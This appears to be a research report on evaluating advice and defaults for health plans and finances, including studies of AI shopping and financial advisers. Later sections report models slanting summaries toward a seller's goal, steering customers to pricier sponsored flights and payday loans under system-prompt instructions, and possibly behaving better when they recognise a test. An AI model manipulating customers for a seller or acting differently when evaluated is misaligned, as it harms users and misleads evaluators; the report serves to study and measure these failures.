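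In the first section's example, everyone started in plan B, and adviser X saved the average person only $81 a year because few followed its advice to switch to plan A. If the employer instead moves everyone to plan A and lets them move back, and 7% do, the average saving is $377. If the employer drops plan B altogether, everyone saves the full $405 without having to read anything, although plan A's premium may change once B's members join it.

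Not everyone can set defaults or shorten menus. A chatbot company can't edit an employer's menu, and nobody sets a default for a saver who picks an index fund on her own. Advice to that saver should be compared with no help. Where somebody does control the menu, an evaluator should also ask whether a good default would have done better than the advice.

### Drug plans assigned at random

A default works better than advice only if people stay in it. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) studies Medicare members who also qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Medicare pays the whole premium of some drug plans for this group, and members pay only a few dollars for each covered prescription. These plans therefore differ mainly in which drugs they cover. In New York in 2009, six of the nine such plans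 covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor.

When someone in this group turns 65, Medicare picks one of the free plans at random and enrols her in it unless she chooses another. She can switch in any month. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues found that 84% of new members started in the plan that Medicare had picked. After five years, only 45% had ever chosen a plan themselves. Luck in the draw can't explain why so few chose, because 92% of members had at least five free plans available, and a random draw would give them their favourite at most one time in five.

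Some plans stop being free each year because their premiums rise above the subsidy. Medicare then moves the members it had placed in them to another free plan, again at random, unless they choose for themselves. Insurers set their premiums before they know the exact subsidy, so whether a plan ends up just above or just below it is partly luck. About 97% of members changed plans when the premium was just above the subsidy, almost all because Medicare moved them, compared with fewer than 1% when it was just below. They could have kept their old plan for a few dollars a month. The new charge drove some people away, but Brot-Goldberg and colleagues estimate that it explains at most a quarter of the difference. Only 0.5% of the people Medicare moved went back within the year.

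The moves affected what medicine people took. Spending on their drugs, most of it public money, fell by 6.4%, or about $213, compared with people whose plans stayed free. The drop lasted at least two years. Some of the people who were moved may have switched to cheaper drugs that worked just as well. If all drugs of the same type were interchangeable, the fall would be 2.1%, which is a lower limit because many are not.

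### When the default was a bad fit

Because Medicare assigned the new plans at random, some people got one that didn't cover many of their drugs. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues ranked the free plans for each person by the share of her earlier prescriptions they covered. People assigned to the worst-fitting fifth of plans cut their drug spending by 12.6%, compared with 4.3% for everyone else Medicare moved. Yet they were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose a plan themselves than people who got the best-fitting plans.

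The result was similar for the tenth of people whose available plans differed most in fit. A bad draw cut their drug spending by nearly 30%, or $1,112, but 7.6% made an active choice, compared with 3.4% after a good draw. Many must have learned at the pharmacy that their plan didn't cover a drug, and they could have returned to their old plan for at most $72 a year.

Brot-Goldberg and colleagues think this kind of inertia is more likely to come from inattention that has little to do with the stakes than from the effort of choosing. People may not know that they can switch, or that plans cover different drugs, and a reminder may catch their attention one year and not the next. Economists usually explain such inertia by the effort of choosing, which people make when enough is at stake. On that account, someone who gives up $1,112 of drugs to avoid choosing, when going back would cost $72, must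 find the effort worse than losing $1,040. The effort explanation would also require a split that is hard to believe, in which 92.4% of people find the effort worse than that loss, 3.4% find it no burden and only 4.2% are in between.

Brot-Goldberg and colleagues tested this on 32,852 people whose plan closed. If the effort of choosing stayed the same for each person, the same people should choose every time, and only about 4% should choose on one occasion but not the other. In fact, 26.5% had picked either the closing plan or its replacement themselves, but not both. Even among those who had picked the closing plan, only 25.6% picked the next one. The researchers acknowledge that the same pattern could appear if the effort changes from year to year, perhaps because of fatigue. But people who are often too tired to pick a plan that would save them hundreds of dollars need a good default just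 as much as people who aren't paying attention.

Some economists have suggested making the default deliberately bad to push people into choosing. In a simple version of the welfare calculation, average welfare is

W = a(v − c) + (1 − a)d

Here a is the share of people who choose for themselves, v is the value of the plan they pick, c is the effort of choosing and d is the value of the default. Lowering d hurts everyone who stays in the default. It can help only if it leads more people to choose and they gain from choosing. In the group with the largest differences between plans, making the default $1,112 worse led about four more people in every 100 to choose, while about 92 stayed and bore the loss. Each of those four would have to gain more than $24,000 to offset that loss, if a dollar of drugs is worth a dollar to the patient. The default should therefore be as good as possible.

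These members were over 65, poor and sicker than average, so people elsewhere may be more willing to opt out. But passive renewal is also common among younger buyers. More than half of the people enrolled through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces had let their cover renew automatically the year before, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Five Key Changes to ACA Marketplaces Amid Uncertainty Over Premium Tax Credit*.

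### Smaller menus for Oregon's school employees

Abaluck and Gruber (2022), in *When Less is More*, studied the effect of removing plans from the menu. Oregon negotiated health insurance premiums for its school employees, and each of about 240 districts decided which plans to offer. Until 2012 a district could offer no more than four. The study covers 92,133 yearly choices among the largest insurer's plans, which all had the same provider network except for one plan with a narrower network. Because the state set the premiums, a district's menu did not affect prices.

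Fewer than half of the employees chose their cheapest plan. Average foregone savings were about $520 a year, rising from about $350 on menus with two plans to between $1,050 and $1,100 on menus with seven. This doesn't prove that long menus did harm, because a longer menu may include a cheaper plan, which raises foregone savings even if nobody pays more. Abaluck and Gruber therefore also compared employees' total costs as their own district's menu changed, adjusting for differences in health and employer contributions. People with seven plans paid $450 a year more than people with two. After Oregon lifted the limit in 2012, the average menu grew from 3.5 plans to 5.4, which by these estimates cost the average employee $157 a year.

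The longer menus did harm because they included worse plans. They don't seem to have overwhelmed employees, which is a common explanation for the harm long menus do. Abaluck and Gruber estimated how people chose from menus of each size, then applied each pattern to the same set of menus. Average foregone savings stayed between $479 and $555, with no upward trend. District managers who kept the menu short had mostly left out the expensive plans, and employees didn't avoid those plans when they were offered.

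A shorter menu therefore helps only if someone competent and well-meaning chooses which plans to remove. Removing the same two plans statewide would have saved only $75 a person, because the worst plans in some districts were good ones in others. An open exchange has no manager to make these choices, and insurers can profit from plans with low premiums and hidden costs. The Oregon results also provide little evidence about removing plans with different networks.

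Abaluck and Gruber then used their model to compare shorter menus with better information. They set the strength of the information so that it would help new employees about as much as each change to the menu, and calculated how much the same information would help returning employees. Most returning employees keep their current plan, and those who switch tend to move only one or two places down the list of plans, even when a plan further down would save them more.

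| Change to the menu | Yearly saving from the change | Saving from information, new employees | Saving from information, returning employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the two worst plans in each district | $245 | $248 | $175 |
| Offer only the best plan in each district | $332 | $329 | $192 |
| Remove the two worst plans for each person | $377 | $375 | $197 |
| Give each person only her cheapest plan | $537 | $510 | $204 |

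Foregone savings on these menus averaged $537. Measured against the original menu, foregone savings would be $292 if the two worst plans in each district were removed, and $362 for returning employees if they received the matching information.

The second and third columns agree by design, so they don't show that information works this well. Abaluck and Gruber point out that most real attempts to inform people have done far less. The last column depends on their assumption that information leaves inertia unchanged. An adviser that explained why an unfamiliar plan was cheaper and helped with the paperwork might reduce that inertia.

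Offering only one plan did surprisingly well in the simulation, where it was the cheapest policy in more than half of cases. Similarly, the low-coverage plan would have suited almost everyone at the university that Leive and colleagues studied. But the simulation held premiums fixed, and an employer that offered only one plan would negotiate with insurers on different terms.

### How a personalised default works

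The last row of the table shows what a personalised default could save if everybody accepted it and its predictions were right. Setting one up takes four steps:

1. **Predict spending.** The organiser uses each person's past bills to estimate what care she may need next year. Abaluck and Gruber, for example, sorted people into ten groups by predicted cost and drew 2,000 people from each group to represent the range of bills that a member might face.
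2. **Rank the plans.** The organiser works out what those bills would cost her under each plan, adds the premium and subtracts any employer contribution. It should first rule out plans that don't cover her doctors or drugs.
3. **Assign a plan.** If the top plan beats her current one by a set margin, it becomes her default.
4. **Allow opting out.** A letter names both plans, their expected costs and the deadline, and gives her an easy way to refuse or to go back later.

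The ranking rule affects both how much members save and how much risk they bear. Among the three plans compared earlier, a rule based on expected cost alone would move a member of plan B to plan C. She would save $505 a year on average, but in a year with $5,000 of bills she would pay $4,300 instead of $3,050. A more cautious rule, which moves people only to a plan that dominates their own, would put her in plan A and save her $405 a year on average. Her expected savings would be $100 a year lower, but the organiser wouldn't need to know how she feels about risk.

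Even the cautious rule can do harm when plans have different doctor networks. Suppose one in five members of plan B is in it because only B covers her doctor, and the organiser doesn't know this. If nobody opts out, moving everyone to A does more harm than good when keeping the doctor is worth more than $2,025 a year to each of those members. The average cost would still fall by $405, so an evaluator who looked only at costs would call the move a success.

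Wrong or missing data cause similar problems. Past bills don't show a planned operation, and a new member may have no past bills on file. Someone who was healthy last year might end up in plan C just before a year of large bills.

The organiser may also move people who had chosen well, and not all of them will opt out. Three-quarters of the Medicare members who had picked their own plan let Medicare pick the next one when theirs closed. Medicare partly protects members who chose their own plan by leaving them in it when it merely stops being free. But exempting everyone who made an active choice also exempts those who actively chose a dominated plan.

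Maine already uses a form of personalised default, assigning low-income Medicare members to drug plans that cover the medicines they have been taking. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues left these members out of their study, so it doesn't show how well the method works.

### Automatic moves on public exchanges

California's marketplace, Covered California, has moved people to better health plans without waiting for them to ask. On the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, people with low incomes get extra help with medical bills only if they take a silver plan. xpostfactoid's *Auto-upgrading in Covered California* (2022), a health policy blog post, compares silver and bronze plans for people with incomes up to 1.5 times the federal poverty line. Their silver plans had a $75 medical deductible and an $800 out-of-pocket maximum, while an ordinary bronze plan had a $6,300 deductible and an $8,200 maximum.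 The two cheapest silver plans in each area had no premium for these people.

For 2022, Covered California began renewing eligible bronze members into a silver plan if their insurer offered a free one with the same network. This is close to the cautious rule above, since the member pays no more in premiums and less for care when she is ill. The exchange didn't need to predict anyone's health. Bronze members had told researchers that they were open to such a move if the insurer and price stayed the same, but wanted some say in the decision, according to Covered California's *Upgrading from Bronze to Silver under the American Rescue Plan* (2021).

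The conditions that made the policy safe also limited its reach. Among renewing members with incomes between 1.38 and 1.5 times the poverty line, 6% were still in bronze plans in 2022. In Los Angeles, for example, the insurer Kaiser Permanente had a free bronze plan, but its silver plan cost $37 a month for a 40-year-old earning $19,000 a year, so the exchange left such members in bronze. The blog's rough estimate is that the exchange automatically moved a few thousand people. Covered California later extended the policy to higher incomes and to silver plans that cost no more than the member's existing plan, and it planned to move about 35,000 people for 2024 (Covered California, 2023).

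Another Californian policy is only partly a default. When people lose Medi-Cal, the state's version of Medicaid, and qualify for subsidised insurance, the exchange, Covered California, selects the cheapest silver plan for them. But its *Plan Selection and Effectuation Policy* requires them to opt in, so anyone who does nothing ends up without cover.

The federal marketplace also used to automatically move people from bronze to silver plans, but the government ended the policy from the 2026 plan year. *Impacts of City of Columbus v. Kennedy on Open Enrollment (OE) 2026* (2025), by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and the federal marketplace, confirms that a court suspended several other parts of the same rules but not the part that ended these moves. State exchanges can still make such moves with the federal health department's approval, according to Families USA's *Marketplace Final Rule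 Sets Major Hurdles to Coverage*. xpostfactoid (2026) reports that low-income members ended up with much less generous cover on average in 2026. Larger premium subsidies expired at the same time, so the end of automatic moves may explain only a small part of the fall.

### Advisers that enrol people themselves

An AI adviser with permission to enrol people is in effect setting a default. If 93% of customers keep the plan it picks, that doesn't show that it picks good plans. When Medicare moved members to plans chosen at random, over 90% accepted the new plan, whether or not it covered their drugs.

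Automatic enrolment also changes which adviser is better. In the first section, adviser Y saved people more than adviser X because it was more persuasive, even though X recommended plan A to everyone and Y recommended it to only 60%. Suppose each adviser now automatically enrols people in the plan it recommends, and 7% opt out. X's average saving rises from $81 to $377, while Y's rises only from $194 to $226. If everyone starts in plan A, X still harms nobody, but Y's average harm grows from $130 to $151. Persuasion hardly matters when enrolment is automatic, so the evaluator should concentrate on recommendation quality.

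A trial could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to one of four groups. The first gets no help, the second gets the adviser's recommendation, the third gets the same recommended plan as a default, and the fourth gets one sensible default for everybody. The difference between the second and third groups would show how much benefit is lost because people don't act on the advice. The difference between the third and fourth would show what personalising adds, which in the Oregon simulation was $205 a year. A fifth group could get the common default and a conversation with the adviser. If the conversation is useful, it should most help people whom the default suits badly, such as those who need a particular doctor.

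The evaluator should compare expected costs in every group and then check later records for harm that cost estimates don't capture. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues found such harm in prescription records even though hardly anyone had opted out. Since so few people correct a bad assignment, an adviser should enrol someone without asking only when the new plan costs no more in any circumstance and covers the same doctors and drugs. For any other switch, the adviser should first get the person's explicit agreement.

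## Tests of AI models without human users

An evaluator who only wants to know whether an AI model recommends good options can ask it directly, without human users. This works best when the right choice is known. For example, the evaluator can describe plans A and B from the first section, ask which one to buy, and count a recommendation of B, the dominated plan, as a failure.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the evaluator should ask many times and vary the order of the plans. If the model recommends B in 30 of 200 attempts, its failure rate is 15%, and people who always followed its advice would forgo about $61 each on average (15% of $405). The evaluator should also compare the failure rate with chance, since picking at random would fail half the time on this menu but seven times in eight on a menu of eight options.

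### One cheaper listing among eight

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, ran tests of this kind in ACES, a simulated online shop. They gave each model a picture of a page with eight listings and asked it to put one in the basket. In the price tests, the listings were identical except that one cost 1%, 5% or 10% less than the rest. In a rating test, one listing had an average rating 0.1 higher on a five-star scale. They told the models to choose something good for a typical person, without mentioning price or ratings.

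The table shows how often each model picked one of the seven worse listings.

| Model | One listing 1% cheaper | One listing 5% cheaper | One listing 10% cheaper | One listing rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
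| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models mostly did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 missed the higher rating four times as often as the version before it, though it almost never missed a lower price.

A failure rate also doesn't measure how much the failures cost. On a $100 item, Claude Sonnet 3.5 would waste an average of 64 cents when one listing was 1% cheaper and $3.25 when one was 10% cheaper. It failed half as often in the second case but wasted five times as much. Evaluators should therefore report the money lost as well as the failure rate.

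Allouah and colleagues also read the models' explanations for their wrong choices. In some cases, the model described all eight listings as identical. In others, it identified the best listing but chose another, either without giving a reason or because it preferred the "standard" price. Perceiving the listings more accurately would fix only the first kind of error.

These tests are much easier than choosing a health plan. The model has to compare one number across eight listings, while a plan's cost depends on its premium, deductible and coinsurance, and on the buyer's likely medical bills. A model that fails here is likely to have trouble with insurance, but passing is only weak evidence that it can work out a plan's cost. Eight identical staplers on one page also look like a test. A model that recognises the test may take more care than it would with a customer, which would inflate its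 score.

Allouah and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because they considered these models too slow for shopping. The results may therefore understate what the same companies' models could do at the time.

### Position, badges and newer models

In a second set of experiments, Allouah and colleagues used eight different products on each page and randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and badges. No page had a single right answer, but a model should have ignored position, which was random and so carried no information about quality.

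A product's position affected the models' choices. The estimates imply that if all eight products were equally attractive, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the one in the middle of the top row about 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to favour the right. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, being in the top row raised a product's chance of being chosen about as much as halving its price. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still affected their choices when they received a plain text list instead of a picture.

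If Gemini 2.5 Flash would otherwise have chosen a product 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised that share to 43%. A "Sponsored" label lowered it from 10% to 8%. Sellers could also raise a product's share, by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, by having another AI model rewrite its description without inventing features.

A health insurance exchange also has to list some plan first, so position could distort an adviser's recommendations there. An evaluator can test for this by shuffling the plans and seeing whether the recommendation changes. The result may not hold after a model update. When the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced a preview version, the model's choices went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top.

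Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on choices between two products. They gave the same choices to 30 people. The order in which people saw the products changed their choices by 4 percentage points, a lower price by 9.4 points, and short sales messages such as "best seller" by 9.9 points. Some of these influences changed some models' choices by more than 90 points. Cherep and colleagues describe the models as strongly biased, but a strong response to price is not necessarily a fault, because an adviser should nearly always choose the cheaper of two equally good products. Buyers have more reason to worry about the models' responses to viewing order and sales messages.

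These models are now old, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the ACES price and rating tests on models from 2026. Going by the trend in the table, current models may well make few mistakes on menus this simple. The nearest recent test, in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026), used GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. It checked whether each model's choices from different menus could all come from one stable mix of preferences. DeepSeek's choices came closer to that standard. The test doesn't measure whether the choices are good, since a model that always chose the most expensive plan would pass.

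### A simulated lifetime of advice

Most financial questions have no dominated option, so an evaluator needs some other standard. A 30-year-old who asks how much to save, for example, could reasonably get several answers. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, used an economic model of how people should spend, save and invest over their lives. In the model, people save while they are earning, draw on their savings when they lose their jobs or retire, and hold fewer shares as they get older.

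To get questions like those that ordinary people ask, the team surveyed about 1,000 American adults and kept the answers of 952. Each respondent wrote three messages to an AI adviser: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the next year, and one asking how to invest. The descriptions of finances averaged 43 words, and only about a third included a dollar amount.

The team then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89, repeating these steps for each year of life:

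1. **Choose a question.** The program drew a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the numbers in that person's messages with those of the simulated person.
2. **Get the advice.** GPT-5.2 answered in 200 words or fewer, with no memory of earlier years.
3. **Turn it into dollars.** A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converted the advice into amounts to spend, save and put into each type of investment.
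4. **Move on a year.** The program applied random changes in pay, employment and investment returns, and the result became the next year's starting point.

In one example, a 22-year-old earned $29,480 and had no savings. GPT-5.2 suggested saving 15% to 30% of pay, so the program saved the midpoint, $6,633. It put $1,000 into safe assets and $5,633 into a broad share fund. But GPT-5.2 had advised saving enough to cover three to six months of essential expenses, starting with $1,000. The conversion to dollars kept only the starting amount, so some of the simulated behaviour may come from the conversion rather than the advice.

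### How the advice compared with current behaviour

Following GPT-5.2's advice would bring most respondents closer to what the economic model recommends. A third of respondents owned no shares, whereas over 99% of the simulated people who followed the advice owned some at some point. Among those who owned shares, the simulated people held 20 to 30 percentage points more of their wealth in them than respondents did. In every age group, more than a fifth of respondents had under $10,000 in savings and investments, but almost all the simulated people had more than that by age 30. GPT-5.2 recommended putting very little into single companies' shares, gold or cryptocurrency. Choukhmane and colleagues found similar results with Gemini 3 Flash.

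This comparison makes the adviser look more helpful than it would be in practice, because the simulated people follow every recommendation for 67 years. In the letter trials, many people didn't act on even one. The simulation's random events also leave out divorces and large medical bills, though these may be why some respondents had so little saved. The gains therefore measure the quality of the recommendations better than they predict how much GPT-5.2 would help its users.

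The advice was also too cautious about spending. To measure this, Choukhmane and colleagues looked for the preferences that would make it sensible. In their model, a person tries to get the highest total of

βᵗ × c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

over all the years of her life, where c is her spending in year t. The number β is the weight she gives to next year's satisfaction compared with this year's, and is usually a little below 1. A higher γ means that she dislikes risk more.

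A β of 1.044 and a γ of 5.2 fitted the advice best. That γ is ordinary, and means that someone would give up about 2.5% of her spending to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower it by 10%. The β is odd because it means caring more about next year than about this one. The simulated people saved a great deal during their careers and then spent little of it. More than 85% of withdrawals in retirement followed a popular rule of taking out no more than 4% of savings a year, while almost nobody in the economic model withdrew so little. People might save this much to leave money to their children, but hardly any respondents had mentioned that.

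The handling of job loss was worse. When a simulated person lost her job, her income and spending both fell by about half, even though she had savings. In the economic model, spending barely falls because she uses her savings to cover the gap. GPT-5.2 mentioned emergency money in 83% of its answers, but its advice did not lead simulated people to use that money when they lost their jobs.

The advice also did little to correct a portfolio after prices moved. If rising prices take someone's shares from 60% to 65% of her wealth, she might sell some to return to 60%. The simulated people left nearly all such changes in place, whereas real investors in an earlier study reversed about half. Choukhmane and colleagues think this happened because the model's advice was mostly about where to put new savings, not what to do with existing ones.

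A more detailed prompt solved some of these problems. The team's "academic prompt" gave the model the person's full finances, stated what returns to expect and told it to act as a professional adviser. Spending then fell less after a job loss and recovered faster, and β dropped to 0.99. Only about 9% of retirement withdrawals stayed within the 4% rule. The response to market movements did not improve. Few people would write such a prompt, but a company could build one into its product and have the software ask users for the missing figures. The simulation didn't allow GPT-5.2 to ask follow-up questions, so a real conversation might go better, or worse if the user gave wrong answers.

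The study treats every broad share fund as the same investment, so it can't measure the harm from choosing a dominated fund. If GPT-5.2 recommended the index fund with the 0.6% fee instead of the matching one with the 0.1% fee, the simulated saver would lose nothing. The sample answer told the 22-year-old to keep fees low and to collect any employer match in full. That is good advice on two of the mistakes described earlier, but one answer can't show how often the model gives it.

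### Who asks and how the model responds

Choukhmane and colleagues also ran the simulation separately with messages from different groups of respondents. They kept the random events the same for each group, so luck in jobs or markets couldn't explain differences between groups.

| Whose messages the simulation used | Difference in wealth at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low instead of high financial literacy | 4.1% lower | Less money in risky assets |
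| No experience of AI financial advice instead of some | 5.7% lower | Less saving |
| Women instead of men | 4.1% lower | Less money in risky assets |

In dollars, the gaps were about $46,000, $100,000 and $60,000. The $46,000 and $60,000 estimates are imprecise enough that chance could explain them, but the evidence for the percentage gaps is stronger.

Lower wealth doesn't prove that the advice was worse. Shares earn more on average but can fall sharply, so someone who asked for safe investments may have got what she wanted. It would be more troubling if the model gave different advice to people who had asked for the same thing.

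To find out, the team took the 83% of respondents' messages that didn't reveal whether a man or a woman had written them. At the start of each, the program inserted "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Some messages by women therefore carried a man's label, and the reverse. The team then estimated

share in risky assets = D × (a woman wrote it) + S × (the label says woman) + group average + chance

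D measures the effect of men and women writing different messages, and S measures the model's response to the label. The group average is adjusted for age, income and employment.

The estimated effect of what people wrote, D, was −0.92 percentage points, and that of the model's response to the label, S, was −0.54. A woman's message with a woman's label therefore led to 1.46 points less in risky assets than a man's message with a man's label. On $100,000 of savings, a woman's label alone would move about $540 out of risky assets.

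That is a small amount, and the model may have been drawing on real average differences in how men and women feel about risk. But an adviser can ask a woman how she feels about risk instead of guessing from her sex. The split also applies only to messages that hadn't mentioned gender, and the gap was larger among those that had. The team didn't run the same experiment for financial literacy or experience with AI.

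The method is more useful to an evaluator than this particular result. Changing one detail in otherwise identical questions shows how the AI model responds to that detail, and swapping one group's questions for another's shows how much depends on the user. A test that uses only expert questions would miss the second effect and overrate the model.

### Advice written for a seller

The tests so far gave the models no reason to favour one option. Brokers, insurers and shops do have reasons to favour one, and they can include them in the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before the customer's first message.

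Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, tested how a language model's summary of fixed facts changes when the model is told to write for an organisation with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. They wrote 160 scenarios in finance, healthcare and six other fields, each with three facts in favour of a product or decision and three against. Twelve versions of language models summarised every set of facts twice, once under neutral instructions and once for such an organisation.

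In one scenario, a family was considering an invented health plan, H03. Under neutral instructions, the summary included the plan's $8,900 out-of-pocket maximum and a warning that costs could be unpredictable. Under instructions to increase enrolments, the maximum became "just $8,900", and the lack of ordinary cover outside the network became an "emergency safety net" that kept premiums low, although none of the facts concerned premiums. The summary ended with an instruction to the family to enrol that day.

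Across all the scenarios, the models rarely left facts out. They included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts under neutral instructions and 98.5% with a goal. But the goal changed how they presented the facts. When Giannouris and colleagues compared each favourable fact with each unfavourable one, the favourable fact came first about 11 percentage points more often with a goal. They also scored each mention of a fact as 1 if its wording helped the organisation, −1 if it hurt and 0 if it was neutral. The average score rose by 0.20, equivalent to one neutral mention in five becoming favourable. The wording shifted in all twelve versions. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version had the lowest overall distortion.

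Another language model scored the wording and agreed with human scoring in 79 of 100 cases. Two people also reviewed the 25 pairs of summaries with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest. They judged the goal-driven summary more misleading than the neutral one in 56% of the high-scoring pairs and 14% of the low-scoring pairs. So the scores roughly track something readers notice.

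Most of these summaries would have passed a fact check. An evaluator can catch the problem by comparing the results of the same question with and without the seller's instructions. Giannouris and colleagues also added an instruction to preserve the practical meaning of every fact. They tried this on two small models, and it cut the change in wording by almost two-thirds. JANUS doesn't show how much money anyone would lose, because each summary covers a single option, with no alternatives to choose from.

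### Sponsored flights and payday loans

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with prices, run by a different team from the one behind the donation experiment. The team used twelve models to repeat an earlier study by Wu and colleagues. Ten of the models had freely downloadable weights, and two were from OpenAI. The system prompt told each model that it worked for a travel site sponsored by certain airlines. A customer then asked for a flight to Mumbai. The model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule for $500 to $700.

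The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended it 61% of the time, and GPT-4o 45%. The sponsored flight cost $750 more, based on the middle of each price range, so a customer who followed the open models' advice would overpay by about $350 on average.

The exact rates depend on which model judges the replies. The models being tested replied in ordinary prose, so the team used another model to identify the flight each reply recommended. The rate was 47% with the main judge, but 65% and 71% when two others judged the same replies. In the team's first attempt, a limit on the length of the judge's output made the rate appear to be 4.7%. An evaluator can avoid much of this trouble by requiring the adviser to name one option in a fixed format, as ACES did with its shopping basket.

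In a further test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the customer's wealth affected the model's recommendations far more than the site's commission did. The model recommended the sponsored flight to customers with $500 in 10% to 15% of cases and to customers with $200,000 in about 90%. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by no more than 7 percentage points. Richer customers can more easily afford the sponsored flight, but recommending it to them is still a mistake if the flights are equally good.

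The paper's title recommends a simple defence. When the customer asked for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations fell to 1% among the open models and to zero in the two OpenAI models. The table probably mattered less than the title suggests, because the request also told the model how to choose. Asking for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, without a table, cut the open models' rate to 2.4%. Neither request would transfer easily to health insurance, where the plan with the lowest premium may not have the lowest expected cost. The customer would have to ask for the expected total cost, and the model would have to calculate it correctly.

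In another experiment, the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, and the customer described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models mentioned the lenders or their loans in all 200 replies, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search, so they include any replies that warned against the loans. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies and concluded that such warnings were very rare. That is a small sample, but even if one reply in ten was a warning, the result would still be very bad.

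The tests show that a seller can steer a model's recommendations towards a much worse option. However, they cover few of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, and the researchers wrote the instructions themselves rather than using those of a real travel site. Measuring how much sponsored advice changes what real shoppers buy requires an experiment with people.

### Chatbots and real plan menus

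The obvious next test would be to give chatbots the real plans on sale in an area, describe a series of customers to them, and compare each recommendation with the plans' calculated costs. No systematic public test of this kind seems to exist.

The closest thing to such a test is a spot check in *Can AI help you shop for health insurance?*, an article by a health policy analyst and former broker. The analyst told ChatGPT about a 50-year-old in Dallas who earned $80,000, needed both hips replaced and would accept any surgeon in a plan's network. The operations would cost about $78,000, enough to reach the out-of-pocket maximum on any plan. The right answer is therefore unusually easy to work out, since the year's cost is just the premium plus the maximum.

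| Cheapest plan of each type, 2026 | Yearly premium | Out-of-pocket maximum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | $6,901 | $10,600 | $17,501 |
| Bronze | $7,264 | $10,600 | $17,864 |
| Silver | $11,193 | $8,900 | $20,093 |
| Gold | $9,866 | $9,000 | $18,866 |

ChatGPT said that bronze plans are usually a poor choice for someone who knows that major surgery is coming. Here the bronze plan would cost $1,002 less than the gold plan and $2,229 less than the silver plan. The catastrophic plan, a type with low premiums and very high deductibles, would cost even less. ChatGPT's rule of thumb, that someone who expects large bills should buy a plan that looks more generous, is the same one that leads people to choose dominated plans.

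The analyst also found errors about which plans and subsidies people could get. ChatGPT told a Minnesota resident earning $30,000 to expect subsidies on the state's marketplace, when that person belonged in a separate state programme. Google's AI used an outdated percentage to calculate what a family earning $100,000 would have to pay towards a standard plan, so its estimate was $460 a year too low.

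A handful of conversations is too few to estimate a failure rate, and the article doesn't say which versions of the chatbots it tested. It also appeared on a site that refers readers to insurance agents, who compete with chatbots. ChatGPT's remark about bronze plans was general guidance, and the article doesn't report which plan ChatGPT finally recommended, so readers can't calculate the foregone savings. A proper test would need many more customers, including some whose future bills are uncertain, and a recorded choice of plan for each. Even then, the evaluator would supply the customers' details. Real users may leave some out or misread the reply, so a model can do better in such a test than with real users.

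## Experiments with people and AI chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave the same medical tasks to three models alone and to people using those models, to measure how much is lost when real users supply the details. The tasks resemble choosing a health plan in that the user knows the facts of the case and the model can use only what she tells it.

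Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The 1,298 participants, all living in the UK, had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. Some used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

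When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases, and participants included one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. The models did worse in conversation partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the information the model needed, and in nine of those the user never added the rest. Participants did worse than the models partly because they had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots offered about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of them were right.

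People with a chatbot picked the right course of action no more often than people without one, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The models alone picked the right course 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time.

Bean and colleagues had another language model play the user, which could save evaluators the cost of recruiting people. The simulated users got better results than the real ones, and their scores were only weakly related to those of real users, so they couldn't show where people would run into trouble.

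All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts, so these percentages are a poor guide to chatbots in late 2026. An evaluator testing a newer model should still measure both drops, because a better questionnaire would fix the first and a single clear recommendation might fix the second.

### Two index funds, one of them dominated

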